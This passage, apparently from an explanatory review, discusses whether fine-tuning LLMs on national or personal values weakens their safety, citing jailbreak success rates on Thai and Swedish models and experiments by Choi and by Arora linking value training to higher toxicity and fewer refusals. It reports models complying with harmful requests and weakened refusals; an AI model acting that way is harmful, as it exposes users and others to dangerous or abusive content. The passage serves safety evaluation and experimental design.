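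The safety results are more worrying. Jailbreak attacks succeeded about twice as often on the Thai model as on Llama3-8B, and more than four times as often on the Swedish one. The Swedish model also gave harmful answers to five of the ten requests without any jailbreak, while Llama3-8B gave none. With only ten requests, the exact rates depend heavily on which ones were chosen. Two of them asked for arguments defending colonialism or slavery, which a history teacher might reasonably want.

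Chae and colleagues cannot say why the Thai and Swedish models were less safe. Fine-tuning may have weakened the safety training in Llama3, or the developers may have started from a version without safety training and added too little of their own. Nothing in the results suggests that Thai or Nordic values were responsible, and Ministral-8B, which comes from a rich Western country, did worst.

### Does teaching values make harmful answers more likely?

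Cultural fine-tuning could cause harm in two ways. A model might learn a harmful value, for example that a disobedient wife deserves to be hit, and give worse advice about marriage. Or the training might disturb the weights behind its refusals, making it more likely to explain how to build a bomb. Chae and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it.

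Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on this in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*. They trained Llama-2 7B separately on 154 value profiles, each a set of scores for the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as power, tradition and hedonism. Fourteen profiles were artificial extremes, and 140 came from real respondents to the European Social Survey. Each model first learned to write arguments that fitted its profile, then to predict how far it would agree with statements about values. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on data unrelated to values.

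They then gave the models 3,000 toxic sentence openings and 17,700 openings about groups that often face prejudice. The table shows how often at least one of ten continuations was toxic, and how often a continuation was negative about the group.

| Training | Toxic | Negative about the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 8% |
| None, with a value profile in the prompt | 18% | 16% |
| Grammar correction | 5% | 12% |
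| General instructions (Alpaca) | 5% | 16% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 6% | 15% |
| Dialogue summaries | 18% | 22% |
| Value profiles, average of 154 models | 31% | 18% |

Negative statements about groups became more common after every kind of fine-tuning, even grammar correction, so the values taught cannot be the main cause. Toxicity, however, nearly doubled only after fine-tuning on the value profiles. Toxic training text does not explain this, since an automatic classifier scored only five of more than 8,000 samples above 50% for toxicity. But the value data consisted of arguments about social issues, and training on arguments might make a model more hostile whatever values they support.

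Comparing the 154 models with one another avoids that problem, because they all had the same kind of training and differed only in their profiles. Models trained to value power gave more harmful answers to requests involving hate speech and discrimination, but fewer to those involving deception or violence. Models trained to value hedonism gave more harmful answers about sexual content and physical harm. Choi and colleagues relate these patterns to findings about people. Some links are hard to explain, though, such as one between universalism (concern for all people and nature) and deception. With ten values and 25 categories of harm, a few links would appear by chance.

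Value training did not make the models more harmful in every category. In three categories of harmful request, the value-trained models scored slightly lower for harmfulness than the model without value training, which scored between 3.5 and 4.3 on a scale where 5 means full compliance. That model therefore had little safety training to lose, so the experiment is better at detecting harm from values than harm from weakened refusals.

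A newer experiment suggests the same thing but has a serious confound. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train eight open models towards 15 values, one at a time. They took pairs from existing preference datasets in which only one answer expressed the value, and always treated that answer as preferred. They then tested the models on about 500 harmful instructions. Training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy increased refusals, while training for violence, deception or, most of all, creativity reduced them.

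However, the tested models also had a prompt telling them to express the value. In the five models that already had assistant training, DPO alone raised the share of answers expressing the value only from about 3% to 4%, while the prompt alone raised it to between 16% and 54%. Much of the change in refusals may therefore come from the prompt. The amount of training data also varied, from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

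Neither experiment trained a model on a country's values. Choi and colleagues chose real respondents because they resembled the extreme profiles, and a national average would be much milder.

### Telling the two causes apart

| Comparison | What a difference in safety would show | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| A tuned model and the model it came from | The total change, but not its cause | Chae and colleagues |
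| Training on values and training on unrelated data | Whether value data do more than fine-tuning in general | Choi and colleagues |
| The same training method with different values | The effect of the values themselves | Choi and colleagues; Arora and colleagues, in part |
| Value training with and without added safety examples | How much of the harm safety training can undo | None of them |

A developer could make the last three comparisons by training two adapters on a country's survey answers and two controls on shuffled answers. One adapter of each kind would also be trained on safety examples. All four should start from a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably, since otherwise there would be no reliable refusals for the training to weaken.

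The choice of test questions matters just as much. Weakened refusals should show up on requests for help making bombs or malware, whatever the adapter learned, while a harmful value should show up mainly in advice on the subject it concerns, and only in the adapters that learned the real answers.

The remedies differ too. If refusals have weakened, the developer can add safety examples and test again. If the model has learned that a husband may hit his wife, the developer has to remove that answer from the training data or train the model specifically against it, because more training in refusing to explain bombs will not help. A model can refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still tell a woman to apologise for being hit, so standard jailbreak tests could easily miss the problem.
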